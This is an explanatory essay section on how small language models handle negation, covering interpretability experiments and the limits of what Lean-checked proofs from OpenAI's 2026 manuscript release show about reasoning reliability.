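A small model may well complete "An animal that cannot fly is a…" with "bird". It could have failed to process the negation, or processed it and still answered wrongly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these cases in six small open models, using 648 pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation.

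Let Δ be the score that the model gives to the right answer for the negated prompt, say "dog", minus its score for "bird". The two measures are then:

- accurate on negation: Δ(negated prompt) > 0
- sensitive to negation: Δ(negated prompt) > Δ(positive prompt)

If changing "can" to "cannot" moves Δ from −5 to −1, the model is sensitive to the negation but still ranks "bird" higher. Most failures were of this kind. The models were sensitive to the negation in 95% to 98% of pairs but accurate on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, compared with at least 91.8% of the positive prompts.

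Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur with "fly" and so makes the answer "bird" more likely. When they stopped these layers from gathering information from the rest of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they tested it on, so the true gain may be smaller. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so this shortcut explains only some of the errors.

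The correct part of the process combines "not" with the word it negates. In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers carry information about "not" to the negated word, and middle layers pass on a vector representing the combination. For "not a gas", this vector raised the score of "solid". The researchers found such vectors for more than 80% of the prompts. For more than 30%, they also found signs that the network suppressed the negated idea.

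Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, studied how models compare two statements. Give each statement a sign p, which is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated, and let m be 1 if both describe the same event and 0 if they don't. Then

r = m × p(premise) × p(claim)

gives the right answer, with +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for unknown. If the premise is "John did not visit Paris", the claim "John visited Paris" gives −1. "John did not visit Paris" gives +1, and any claim about Rome gives 0.

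Only three of the seven small models tested were accurate enough on this task, and the researchers examined two of them, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. They replaced part of a model's internal vector with the same part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. When they replaced the part for the product of the signs, the answer changed as predicted more than 99% of the time. But when the events match, that product is the same as the answer, so the researchers may simply have copied the answer from the other prompt.

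A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers started with a prompt about two different events, where the answer is "unknown", and replaced its sign part with the one from another "unknown" prompt. They then replaced its event part with the one for matching events from a third prompt. Replacing only one part produced the predicted "true" or "false" in at most 12.5% of cases, compared with 63% to 99% when both were replaced. The networks therefore combine the two pieces of information roughly as the formula describes. However, the sign part did not behave consistently when moved between matching and non-matching prompts, so it isn't a general-purpose symbol for polarity.

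This internal signal was more stable than the models' answers. The part that the researchers had identified using "did not" also worked in at least 98% of cases for forms such as "never" and "failed to". On 155 groups of four natural sentence pairs, which cover every combination of negated and affirmative statements, Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of individual pairs right but all four right in only 54.8% of the groups. The figures for Phi-4 Mini were 54.8% and 18.1%.

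The experiments also combine at most two signs. A sentence with many nested uses of "it is not the case that" would require multiplying many signs. This is the PARITY problem, on which transformers rarely generalise to strings longer than those in training unless they write out intermediate steps.

### What the 2026 proofs show

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

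Long proofs are a severe test of depth because one invalid step can ruin a proof, and errors accumulate over the steps as they do over the hops of a looped network. A system that never corrects its mistakes needs an error rate below 0.07% per step to have an even chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. A system that produces long valid proofs must therefore make very few errors or find and repair most of them.

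Assuming that the unreleased model is a transformer, like OpenAI's earlier GPT models, the result shows that a transformer-based system that reasons at length can sustain valid inference far beyond the depths in the tests above. The failures of small or older models therefore do not show that such systems are incapable of long logical arguments. The result also fits the theory of chain of thought, which predicts that written steps allow transformers to solve problems they could not solve in one pass.

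The model could work through intermediate steps in the proofs, so they are not evidence about answers given in a single pass. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are far more capable than the small networks in most controlled experiments, but they still made many errors on simple inferences when they had to answer immediately. The proofs also don't show that smaller models share the ability, and the small open models did badly even on rules that fit on a page.

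The proofs also don't establish that the model is reliable on every item. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are its successes. Successes alone can't show how often the model reasons badly, though failing to solve an open problem isn't a sign of bad logic. A method that works on one attempt in 20 has a 95% chance of working at least once in 60 attempts, and an automatic checker can discard the failures. Someone who asks once, without a checker, has only a one-in-20 chance of getting a correct answer. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after release because of a sign error, which can reverse a result much as a lost "not" can.

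Finally, Lean removes the difficulty that most of the tests in this section measure, because negation has one exact meaning in its notation. In English, "not" can have any of the four readings above or merely invite agreement. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question in English. A model could therefore prove a difficult theorem in Lean and still misread a simple question in English about Alice's brothers.
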